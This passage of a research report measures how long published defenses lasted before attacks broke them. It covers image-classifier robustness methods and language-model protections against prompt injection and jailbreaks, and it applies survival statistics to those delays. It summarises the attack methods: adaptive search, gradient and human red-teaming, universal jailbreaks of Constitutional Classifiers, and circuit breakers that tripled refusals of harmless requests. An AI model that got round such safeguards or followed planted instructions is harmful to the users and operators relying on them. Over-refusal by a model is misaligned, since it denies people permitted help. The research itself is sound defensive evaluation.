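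On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues proved 49% accuracy against any change with a Euclidean size below 0.5. This guarantee has lasted partly because it covers only small changes. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a colour image of the usual size, alters each value by about a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record. An attacker who may change every value by 4/255, a common limit for ImageNet, can make a change of Euclidean size about 6, twelve times larger.

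In 2022 two teams attacked guarantees of this kind through rounding errors. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In May, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found adversarial examples inside the certified distance for linear classifiers and some neural networks with other kinds of certificate. In July, Voráček and Hein constructed a case in which the usual randomized smoothing procedure certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lay 0.8 away.

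Their method exploits rounding. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the rounded sum can still carry some information about the original value. A classifier built for the purpose can use this information to work out which image the noise was added to. It can then give different answers for the original image and its neighbour even though their noisy copies overlap heavily, a result the proof rules out for exact numbers.

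These attacks showed that ordinary software could issue false certificates, but they did not refute the theorem. They also gave little reason to think that certificates for normally trained classifiers were far wrong, because the false certificates for smoothing depended on a specially built classifier. Voráček and Hein supplied a corrected procedure that runs at almost the same speed and gave very similar results for the image classifiers they tested. Randomized smoothing therefore counts as unbroken, with a note about its implementation. A reader who takes the software's output to be the central claim would date the break to July 2022, after 41 months.

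### Explaining the long delays

| Defense | First public | First break | Delay | Likeliest reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifiers | February 2018 | February 2020 | about 2 years | few attackers, many defenses |
| Barrage of random transforms | June 2019 | February 2022 | about 32 months | no official code, flawed gradients |
| Blacklight | June 2020 | March 2023 | about 33 months | no attack suited to it |
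| Diffusion-based purification | May 2022 | March 2023 | 10 months | costly to test |
| Adversarial training | June 2017 | none | over 9 years so far | strong within its limits |
| Randomized smoothing | February 2019 | none | almost 8 years so far | proof |

A shortage of attackers best explains why generative classifiers stood for two years. Carlini estimated in 2020 that authors had submitted between 50 and 100 defenses to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, or 150 to 300 across the three. He and three colleagues had spent two months on thirteen defenses, or less than three weeks of one person's work on each. At that rate, the four of them would have got through 78 defenses in a year.

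Researchers also have little reason to attack a single defense. Carlini and colleagues note that academics rarely count breaking one defense as a research contribution, so attackers tend to publish when they can break eight, ten or thirteen together. A weak defense may therefore stand until someone finds enough similar ones to break with it. Feng and colleagues broke Blacklight together with three similar defenses.

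Neglect explains BaRT's survival less fully. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) chose it for black-box testing a year after it appeared, noting that its designers had run only white-box attacks. Outsiders lacked the original system, so Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild BaRT with its designers' help before they could attack it. A less determined team might have stopped there. But missing code cannot explain everything, since Brendel and Bethge rebuilt and broke the saturated networks in ten days.

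The attack that halved the rebuilt BaRT's accuracy took the same 40 steps as the one it replaced and differed only in using better gradients. BaRT's designers had believed that the amount of computation needed for a successful attack would protect it. NVIDIA compares the defense to cryptography, where an attack can be possible in principle but require too much computation to attempt. It also reports that the designers' tests used almost a year of computing time on its DGX machines, which may have discouraged people from checking them.

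The compute needed for a thorough attack better explains how long diffusion-based purification stood, because a more thorough version of a known attack was enough to lower its claimed robustness. Even so, the first such attack came only ten months after DiffPure was published. DiffPure was prominent, and its claim to have beaten adversarial training gave other researchers a reason to use that much compute to test it.

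None of the four explanations fits Blacklight well. Breaking it took few resources, and Li and colleagues had tried attacks much more efficient than any then in use, but all of them sent images similar enough for Blacklight to detect. The best-known way to disguise queries, with small random rotations and shifts, usually ruined the attacker's measurements. Blacklight lasted until someone thought of using its refusals as information. Its survival until then is some evidence of strength, but only against the attacks people had at the time.

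The best explanation for why adversarial training has lasted is that it is strong. The evidence for this is the number of serious attacks that have failed against it. Its age alone would prove little, since BaRT also looked strong for more than two years. Failed attacks are hard to count because researchers seldom publish them. However, researchers test nearly every new attack on image classifiers against adversarial training, so its record includes many failures that would go unreported for other defenses.

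## How long defenses for language models have stood

On 10 October 2025, Nasr and colleagues posted attacks on twelve defenses for language models, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted text from outside material, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds an automatically optimised instruction to refuse harmful requests. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters meant to recognise malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly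 doesn't know, such as a secret key that the model won't repeat if it is following planted instructions.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), an automated search in which a language model proposes changes, and people. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the team used only the attackers it thought most likely to work, and it checked the successes by hand. Two of the researchers were testing their own work, since Sitawarin had helped design StruQ and Schulhoff wrote the web page that the study cites for prompt sandwiching.

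The results depend heavily on the underlying model. The team ran most of the prompt-injection tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads messages and files that may contain planted instructions. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47% on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AgentDojo's built-in attack, which never changes, failed every time on GPT-5 Mini even with no defense, so a paper that used only that model and that attack could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing.

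For every defense in the group with a claimed attack success rate near zero, the actual rate was higher by far more than the ten points that the overstatement rule requires for a break. Even PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, let through 71% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### First public dates and earlier breaks

| Defense | First public | Attack success, October 2025 | Delay to 10 October 2025 | Earlier break |
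|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching | 2023 or earlier | 95% | at least 21 months | March 2025 |
| RPO | January 2024 | 98% | 20 months | |
| StruQ | February 2024 | 100% | 20 months | May 2025 |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | 99% | 19 months | |
| Protect AI detector | 2024 | 90% | 9–21 months | March 2025 |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | 100% | 16 months | July 2024 |
| PIGuard | October 2024 | 71% | 11 months | |
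| MELON | February 2025 | 95% | 8 months | |
| Data Sentinel | April 2025 | every case tested | 6 months | |
| PromptGuard 2 | April 2025 | 94% | 5–6 months | |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | 96% | 3 months | |
| Model Armor | 2025, month uncertain | 90% | under 10 months | |

Where the last column is empty, the delay is a maximum, because someone may have published an earlier attack in a place that few researchers cite.

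Several defenses were public before the dates given in the study's reference list. Nasr and colleagues cite a November 2024 version of RPO, whose preprint first appeared that January. Using the later date would cut RPO's delay from 20 months to 11. They cite an October 2024 page on prompt sandwiching, but the method was in use by 2023. For PIGuard they cite the 2025 conference paper, but its designers had posted the work in October 2024 under the name InjecGuard. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists preprints of Spotlighting from March 2024, MELON from February 2025 and Data Sentinel from April 2025.

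The batch date is most misleading for circuit breakers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, posted as a preprint on 6 June 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues trained models to disrupt their own internal activity when it starts to lead towards harmful output. They tested the defense against several white-box attacks. One that works on the numerical form of the prompt inside the model succeeded 15.7% of the time on one model and 9.6% on another.

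Gray Swan, an AI security company, publicly released the code and models in July. Within days, on 15 July, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024) reported weaknesses. The post is thin evidence for a break, because one of its tests used a single example and a reader objected that the experimenters had adjusted the attack on that same example. The post also reported that the defended model refused 38.5% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 4%.

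According to PromptLayer's *Are Circuit Breakers Really Safe?* (2024), Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler of the Technical University of Munich produced a firmer result a week later, on 22 July. They used a better-tuned attack of a kind that Zou and colleagues had already tried, so it clearly fell within the threat model. It succeeded more than half the time on both models with one answer per prompt, and every time when the attacker could generate several answers per prompt.

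Circuit breakers therefore stood for 46 days, or 39 if the blog post counts. Measuring to the October 2025 study would give 491 days, which overstates the time more than tenfold.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight prompt-injection defenses, with a success rate above 50% against each. Their attacks were gradient-based and needed access to the model's weights. The October study also tested two of the eight, prompt sandwiching and Protect AI's detector. The March date shortens the delay for prompt sandwiching from at least 21 months to at least 14, and the delay for Protect AI's detector to between 2 and 14 months, assuming that both teams tested the same version.

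March seems the right date for the break, because sandwiching came with no stated threat model that excluded white-box attackers. Someone who used it only with a commercial model could say that the March attack did not apply, since an attacker usually can't see such a model's weights. But the October search attack needed no access to weights, and it removes any remaining doubt that the defense fails.

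The March study is also a batch paper, so its date is only the latest by which each of the eight defenses was first broken. Two others in the group, paraphrasing incoming text and rejecting improbable text, had circulated since at least September 2023, about 18 months before the study. Researchers had proposed these generic techniques as baselines, often without claiming strong robustness. The delay therefore means little, since attackers had few claims to refute.

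StruQ was also broken earlier, in a preprint that Jia and colleagues posted in May 2025, about 15 months after StruQ appeared. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that they raised attack success to nearly 100% on one benchmark and to between 80% and 100% on another. With the same class of optimised attack, they reached 46% and 88% against SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign still counts as a separate defense with a three-month delay because it has its own publication date and claim.

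Designers occasionally report breaks of their own defenses. Munirathinam released a set of detectors in April 2026 and, in a revision dated 28 July, reported that an adaptive attacker had reduced the number of attacks one detector caught from 19 of 20 to none. The report came about three months after the release and is based on a small test of 20 attacks.

### Why these breaks are harder to date

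Many language-model defenses are services that the vendor can change at any time, whereas an image defense is usually a fixed program that anyone can run years later. Google does not publish the model behind Model Armor, so an outsider who repeats the October attack today may be testing a different filter under the same name. If the attack now fails, Google may have fixed the weakness or only blocked those particular attacks. For a hosted product, the record should give the test date and, where the vendor provides one, the version.

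Some breaks appear first on social media. In mid-July 2024, a post on X reported that someone had jailbroken a Gray Swan model in three hours. The model used circuit breakers, probably alongside other safety training. Such a post gives a precise date but may give others nothing to test. People who jailbreak a model into giving dangerous information also have a good reason not to publish the details, so often only the vendor can confirm the result. Like comments on conference submissions, such posts are best counted only if others can repeat the attack.

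It is also hard to tell whether an attack on a language model worked. Anyone can check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but a language model may agree to a harmful request and then give a vague or false answer. Researchers often have another language model judge the answer. Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable, and that their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving anything useful. In their competition among human attackers, the automatic scoring made enough mistakes that they appointed people to hear appeals.

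The number of attempts matters too. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in which prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures for ten and a hundred would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The real figures rise more slowly, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A defense could still pass or fail the overstatement rule depending only on how many attempts the tester allows.

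Success rates from competitions are especially hard to interpret. In one of the challenges that Nasr and colleagues ran, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants differed in skill and effort, and the submissions with and without the filter were not a matched sample. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%. The first confirmed success is much more useful for dating a break than the average over all entrants.

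### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen what users send to a model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, with an emphasis on chemical weapons. It aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that each get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question.

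The preprint of 31 January 2025 described two versions of the defense. Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack the first, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The second version mostly fixed these problems, and in automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on the undefended model to 4.4%.

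From 3 to 10 February, Anthropic let the public try to make a demonstration system answer eight forbidden questions. By its account, 339 people took part, spending roughly 3,700 hours and holding more than 300,000 conversations. Within ten days of the defense becoming public, four of them had succeeded on all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

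Whether this was a break depends on which claim is treated as central. A single universal jailbreak refutes the claim that the classifiers stop all of them, but one successful participant is almost no evidence against the 4.4% average. Anthropic had also warned at the launch that some universal jailbreaks might get through and said it expected them to take much more effort to find, which the test did not contradict. The case probably belongs in the record as a disputed break after no more than ten days, since the defense's stated purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks.

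Ten days would put Constitutional Classifiers level with the saturated networks of 2017, but that figure doesn't measure how much effort the attackers spent. The February test took well over a thousand times as many hours as Carlini had needed to break the honeypot defense, though many of the test's participants were probably not experts. Anthropic also encouraged a quick break by opening the system to everyone at once and offering prizes. When a vendor invites attacks in this way, attackers will tend to break its defense quickly.

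Anthropic has used the name Constitutional Classifiers for several systems with different designs. It deployed one version with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In January 2026 it described a successor that needs less compute, and reported that 1,700 hours of testing had found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The following month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an automated black-box attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack triggered many alarms while it was searching, so a vendor that watches for repeated violations might catch it. This result does not by itself establish that the January version had been broken by then, so that version needs its own entry.

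### Defenses that limit what an agent may do

All twelve defenses in the October study rely on a model to tell good text from bad, or to behave well after reading bad text. A newer group of defenses is designed for models that will sometimes be fooled. These defenses limit the damage by controlling the actions an agent can take, such as sending an email or paying a bill.

CaMeL, public since March 2025, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, while the other reads outside material but cannot act. Before each action, the system checks where every piece of information came from and whether the rules allow that use. Progent (April 2025) checks each action against a list of permissions, which a language model writes and updates. DRIFT (June 2025) plans the agent's actions in advance and has a language model check departures from the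 plan. ROPE (August 2026) blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as a payee's account number, came from outside material instead of the user.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because its plan does not depend on what the attacker writes, so their attacks would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios. Five of CaMeL's designers were on their team, but their reason is sound. They also warn that defenses like CaMeL suit only some tasks.

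Two evaluations from June 2026 began to fill this gap. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defenses on five models with an automated search that sees only whether its attempts succeed. A later revision added ROPE. These are the results for six conditions on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Defense | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
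|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard, a filter, looked perfect until it faced an attack adapted to it. The four defenses that limit actions held up much better. Across all five models, the adaptive attack succeeded at most 9.0% of the time against any of these four defenses, and at most 1.8% against CaMeL.

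The difference was largest when users left decisions to the agent, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. On such tasks, the attack got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user specified exactly what to do. If the user has told the agent to follow whatever a document contains, a planted instruction can look like ordinary content, which makes it hard for a filter to detect. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% for every type of task.

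This protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. On GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 26.3%, compared with 66.7% for the undefended agent. The loss depends on the model and the tasks. With a stronger model, CaMeL's designers had reported 77% of tasks completed under attack, against 84% without the defense. Progent barely reduced task completion on AgentDojo, but on a second, more open-ended benchmark it completed less than 7% of tasks on both models tested. On GPT-4o-mini, it also let a fixed attack succeed 15.2% of the time on that benchmark. ROPE did best there, completing 43.3% of tasks on the same model, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and limiting the adaptive attack to a 2.9% success rate. However, Ma also led the design of ROPE, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

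In the second evaluation, Narisetty and colleagues tested only Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 25.8% without the defense to 4.2% with it, and to 2.6% when the attack was written to mislead the model that updates the permissions. One group had no successful attacks even without Progent. Excluding that group, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about fifteen times as many model calls.

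Both evaluations used weaker attacks than Nasr and colleagues had. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack, and they suspect that softening its wording to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey it. Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds of search for each target. Their 28.0% success rate against PIGuard is well below the 49% to 71% measured in the October study, which used different models and allowed up to 800 queries. A more determined attacker might also do better against the defenses that limit actions.

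On this evidence, CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT count as unbroken. Progent claimed a 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the highest rate in either evaluation on that benchmark was 8.2%, which is within the ten-point margin. The 15.2% comes from a benchmark that the claim did not cover, but it is a reason to doubt that Progent will hold. By the end of August 2026, CaMeL had stood for 17 months, Progent for 16 and DRIFT for 14. Few outsiders had seriously attacked any of them in that time.

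Their claims are also narrow. CaMeL's designers say that it does not protect against planted text that only makes the agent give the user a misleading summary, and they demonstrated two indirect ways for information to leak from the system. An attacker who used one of those leaks would do real damage, but this would not count as breaking the defense because its designers never claimed to prevent such leaks.

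## Calculating a typical delay from incomplete records

The delays of CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT are still running. Any figure for how long defenses typically last has to take account of such cases as well as the finished ones. These are the cases with usable dates, counted from first public version to first public break and listed roughly from shortest to longest:

| Defense | First public | First valid break | Delay |
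|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated networks | 27 March 2017 | 6 April 2017 | 10 days |
| Constitutional Classifiers (disputed) | 31 January 2025 | by 10 February 2025 | at most 10 days |
| Circuit breakers | 6 June 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 46 days |
| Pixel Deflection | winter 2017–18 | spring 2018 | 2–3 months |
| Representation-guided denoiser (disputed) | winter 2017–18 | February 2018 | 2–3 months |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 3 months |
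| Munirathinam's detector | April 2026 | 28 July 2026 | about 3 months |
| Six ICLR 2018 defenses | 27 October 2017 | 1 February 2018 | 97 days each |
| Attacks Meet Interpretability | October 2018 | February 2019 | 3–4 months |
| PromptGuard 2 | April 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 5–6 months |
| Data Sentinel | April 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 6 months |
| Defensive distillation | 14 November 2015 | 14 July 2016 | 8 months |
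| MELON | February 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 8 months |
| Model Armor | 2025 | 10 October 2025 | under 10 months |
| Diffusion-based purification | May 2022 | March 2023 | 10 months |
| PIGuard | October 2024 | 10 October 2025 | 11 months |
| Protect AI detector | 2024 | March 2025 | 2–14 months |
| Prompt sandwiching | 2023 or earlier | March 2025 | at least 14 months |
| StruQ | February 2024 | May 2025 | 15 months |
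| Honeypots | April 2019 | 15 September 2020 | 17 months |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | 10 October 2025 | 19 months |
| RPO | January 2024 | 10 October 2025 | 20 months |
| Generative classifiers | February 2018 | 19 February 2020 | 2 years |
| Barrage of random transforms (disputed) | June 2019 | February 2022 | 32 months |
| Blacklight | June 2020 | March 2023 | 33 months |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 27 October 2017 | October 2020 | almost 3 years |
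| DRIFT | June 2025 | none known | at least 14 months |
| Progent | April 2025 | none known | at least 16 months |
| CaMeL | March 2025 | none known | at least 17 months |
| Randomized smoothing | February 2019 | none known | almost 8 years so far |
| Cascade adversarial training | autumn 2017 | none known | about 9 years so far |
| Adversarial training | June 2017 | none known | over 9 years so far |

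Sabre is missing because the date its paper first became public is uncertain, and ROPE is missing because its only known test comes from its own lead designer.

Attackers have broken 31 of these 37 defenses, after delays ranging from ten days to almost three years. The median delay, Data Sentinel's, is about six months. The dates for Model Armor and the Protect AI detector are so vague that the median could be as low as three to four months if both were broken early.

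### What the median leaves out

That median covers only defenses that somebody broke. Adversarial training has already lasted more than six years longer than any broken defense in the table, but the median excludes it. If someone broke it tomorrow, its nine years would enter the calculation and raise the median, so defenses would appear to last longer because one had failed.

Researchers who study software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, have the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) looked for public exploits, meaning published code that takes advantage of a flaw, for 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found them for 3,164, or about 4%. For those, the median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91 days. Both figures exclude the roughly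 96% of vulnerabilities that had no public exploit by the end of the study, so the median alone could give the impression that nearly every flaw has one within a week.

Specialists can make this mistake too. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) summarises the same research as showing that 75% of vulnerabilities have an exploit within 28 days, but that can be true only of the 4% that ever had an exploit.

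### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

If a defense has not been broken, its delay is longer than its present age by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such a delay *right-censored*. Leaving these defenses out makes the typical delay too short, and so does treating them as if they were broken today.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial:

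S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over every tᵢ ≤ t.

S(t) is the estimated share of defenses that last longer than t. The tᵢ are the delays at which breaks occurred, dᵢ is the number of defenses broken at delay tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unbroken and under observation just before tᵢ. The symbol ∏ means that the factors are multiplied together, and each factor is the share of the nᵢ defenses that lasted past tᵢ. A defense that is still standing counts in every nᵢ up to its present age, then drops out without lowering the estimate.

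Suppose attackers have broken three of five defenses, after 3, 10 and 20 months, and the other two are still standing at ages of 6 and 12 months. The median of the three finished delays is 10 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate falls in three steps:

- At 3 months, one of five breaks: S = 4/5.
- At 10 months, one of the remaining three breaks: S = 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or 53%.
- At 20 months, the last one under observation breaks: S = 0.

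*Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, defines the median survival time as the time when S(t) first drops to 50%. For the defenses in this report, the median is 20 months, twice the median for the broken defenses alone, though the last step down to 50% depends on a single defense. A mean would be harder to estimate because it depends on how long the last surviving defenses will remain unbroken.

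The Kaplan–Meier method gives a median of eight to ten months for all 37 defenses in the table, instead of six. This is probably still far too short, because the method can correct for unbroken defenses in the table but not for defenses missing from it. Most of the 37 are included because someone broke them, and most of the others because they are well known for having survived. Few of the 1,652 papers found in the search behind *AutoAdvExBench* have a known break.

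Restricting the data can bring the same bias back. Przymus and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method to study how long software projects take to fix known vulnerabilities, and found a median of 34 days. But they kept only fixes made within a year of a vulnerability's publication, which cut their data from about 97,700 cases to 62,800. Because this excluded the slowest fixes, the true median is probably longer.

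The method also assumes that defenses that drop out of observation were as likely to be broken later as those that stayed. This is reasonable if they drop out only because they were published recently. It would be wrong to drop a defense when its code stops running, because such defenses are also harder to break.

### Nine defenses from one conference

A cohort avoids the selection problem because its members are chosen by publication date, regardless of what happened to them later. The nine ICLR 2018 defenses are close to being a cohort. Athalye and colleagues examined every accepted defense that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and they reported on the two they could not break as well as the seven they said they had broken.

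ICLR's *6th International Conference on Learning Representations* lists the submission deadline as 27 October 2017 and the decision date as 29 January 2018. The attacks appeared on 1 February 2018, 97 days after the deadline. Counting from the deadline gives all nine defenses the same start date, although adversarial training had been public since June 2017.

As first announced, the attacks broke seven of the nine if the partial break of Defense-GAN counts, so

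S(97 days) = 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

If the partial break does not count, the surviving share is 3/9. No defense had dropped out of observation by then, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals the simple share of survivors.

Two later attacks change the calculation. In their 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues still listed Defense-GAN as a challenge for others. By July 2019, *The Robust Manifold Defense* had cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits that attack with breaking the defense. The original attack on stochastic activation pruning turned out to be invalid, and a valid one followed in October 2020.

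| Breaks counted on 1 February 2018 | After 97 days | After July 2019 | After October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, as announced | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Six, without the partial break | 3/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Six, without the invalid break | 3/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |
| Five, without either | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |

In the last row, for example, the calculation is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/3) = 2/9. The surviving share ends at 2/9 whichever rule applies. The median delay is also 97 days under any of the rules, because more than half of the nine defenses were broken on the first date.

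The median is much less reliable than this agreement suggests. Suppose the cohort included all thirteen defense papers that ICLR accepted that year, and nobody had broken the other four by October 2020. After the six valid breaks at 97 days, counting Defense-GAN, 7 of the 13 defenses, or 54%, would remain unbroken. That share would not drop below 50% until the valid attack on stochastic activation pruning, so the median would be almost three years instead of three months.

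Including only accepted papers also biases the cohort against short delays. ICLR announced its decisions on day 94. If a reviewer had broken a defense in November, the conference would probably have rejected the paper, and it would never have entered the cohort. These nine papers therefore had little chance of showing a delay much shorter than the one observed. A cohort of all submissions would not have this bias.

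Nine defenses is also a small sample. The usual formula for the standard error when no defense has dropped out, √(S(1 − S)/n), gives about 16 percentage points for S = 3/9 and n = 9. This understates the uncertainty because the formula assumes independent breaks, and one team produced all of these in a single project.

The two surviving defenses lasted for different reasons. Many attackers have tested adversarial training, and its measured accuracy has barely changed. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), lowered the accuracy of the original MNIST model from 89.62% to 88.50%, a smaller drop than on CIFAR-10. Cascade adversarial training survived mainly because its claimed accuracy under attack was only 16%. An attack would have to lower that to 6% or less to count as a break under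 the overstatement rule, and few researchers would bother to try.

### Thirteen defenses with one break date

A paper that breaks several defenses at once gives them all the same break date, except any that someone had already broken. On 19 February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues published attacks on thirteen defenses. Their citations date one of these to 2018, seven to 2019 and five to 2020.

Write B for the shared break date and pᵢ for the publication date of defense i. Its delay is B − pᵢ, so the difference between the delays of two defenses in the batch is

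(B − pᵢ) − (B − pⱼ) = pⱼ − pᵢ.

When one paper breaks two defenses, the difference between their delays is just the gap between their publication dates. The older defense always has the longer delay, however hard either one was to break. If the paper that broke all thirteen defenses had come out six months later, in August, every delay would have been six months longer.

The October 2025 study of language-model defenses shows how misleading this can be. RPO stood for 20 months and MetaSecAlign for three, but the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 96% against MetaSecAlign. RPO's delay was longer because it was published earlier, so the delays don't show which defense was stronger.

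Breaks reported in batches also make a record look larger than it is. The 31 breaks in the combined table come from 18 separate publications or public tests, and the October 2025 study accounts for eight of them. Counting each of the 18 once, using the median delay for each batch, raises the overall median from about six months to about eight.

Catalogs of software vulnerabilities have a similar problem. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected the earliest evidence of exploitation for 3,756 vulnerabilities, but 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalog had listed or imported a backlog. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed 287 vulnerabilities on its catalog's first day. Such dates record when someone compiled the catalog. Exploitation had begun earlier, often by years, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy left these dates out when calculating delays.

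A record of defenses should include those broken in batch papers. If nobody had published an earlier attack, the defense's claim stood unrefuted until the batch paper appeared, so the delay correctly measures how long the claim stood, though not how hard the defense was to break. The record should mark batch breaks so that an analyst can include them when studying how long claims stood and exclude them when studying difficulty. When estimating the uncertainty, the analyst should treat each batch as one event.

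The thirteen defenses are also not a representative sample, so they don't show that every defense of the period was weak. Tramèr and colleagues wanted varied examples to teach from, and where two defenses relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. Carlini described the thirteen as defenses that had looked interesting. The team did fix the list in advance and report every result, so they did not hide any failed attacks.

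Croce and Hein found a much lower share of failures in their selection of defenses. They ran AutoAttack, without adapting it to each defense, on 49 models that use no randomness, taken from recent conference papers, and accuracy fell more than ten points below the published figure for 13 of them (27%). It fell by that much for seven of nine randomized models. Many of the 49 used some form of adversarial training, which helps to explain the lower share. An attack designed for each model would probably have found more false claims. The selection is also incomplete, because some authors did not reply or could not supply their models or code.

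Croce and Hein also tested three of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined. One was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and so makes the gradient useless. Its accuracy was 18.5% in their tests, compared with the claimed 52.4%. This result would have given the defense a break date in 2020 even without the February paper.

A simple model shows how much the typical delay can depend on attackers' attention. Suppose each defense receives serious outside attacks at an average rate of a per year, and a fraction q of them succeed. If the attacks arrive at random, then

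S(t) = e^(−aqt), and the median delay is ln 2/(aq).

If every serious attack succeeds (q = 1) but a defense attracts only one per decade on average, the median delay is about 6.9 years. With two attacks a year, it is about four months, even though the defense is just as weak. A measured delay gives only the product aq, so telling a strong defense from a neglected one requires a count of the serious attacks that failed.

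### Computing time until failure

Some research on adversarial examples already uses survival analysis, but to measure effort. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Robustness Modelling for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, model the computing time that passes before an attack makes a network misclassify an image. They write h(t) for the rate of failure at time t among cases that have not yet failed, which gives

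S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(τ) dτ).

This S(t) is the chance that the network has made no mistake after t units of computing time. Meyers and colleagues fit standard curves to it to estimate how the time to failure changes with the number of layers or the size of the permitted change to the image. They then divide the training time per image by the expected time to failure. If training takes one second per image and an attack succeeds in a hundredth of a second, the ratio is 100. They regard a model as broken when the ratio is far above 1, because the defender needs much more computing time than the attacker. They found that larger networks took much longer to train and gained little robustness.

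These computing times can't substitute for calendar delays. The honeypot defense, for example, stood for about seventeen months but took only hours to break. Computing time would be useful in a separate column of the record, because it could help distinguish a defense that was hard to break from one that nobody had tried to break.

### What a systematic study would need

No published study appears to have measured the delay from publication to break for a cohort of defenses, but survival studies of software vulnerabilities are common. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) reviews several and adds one for flaws in the Linux operating system's core.

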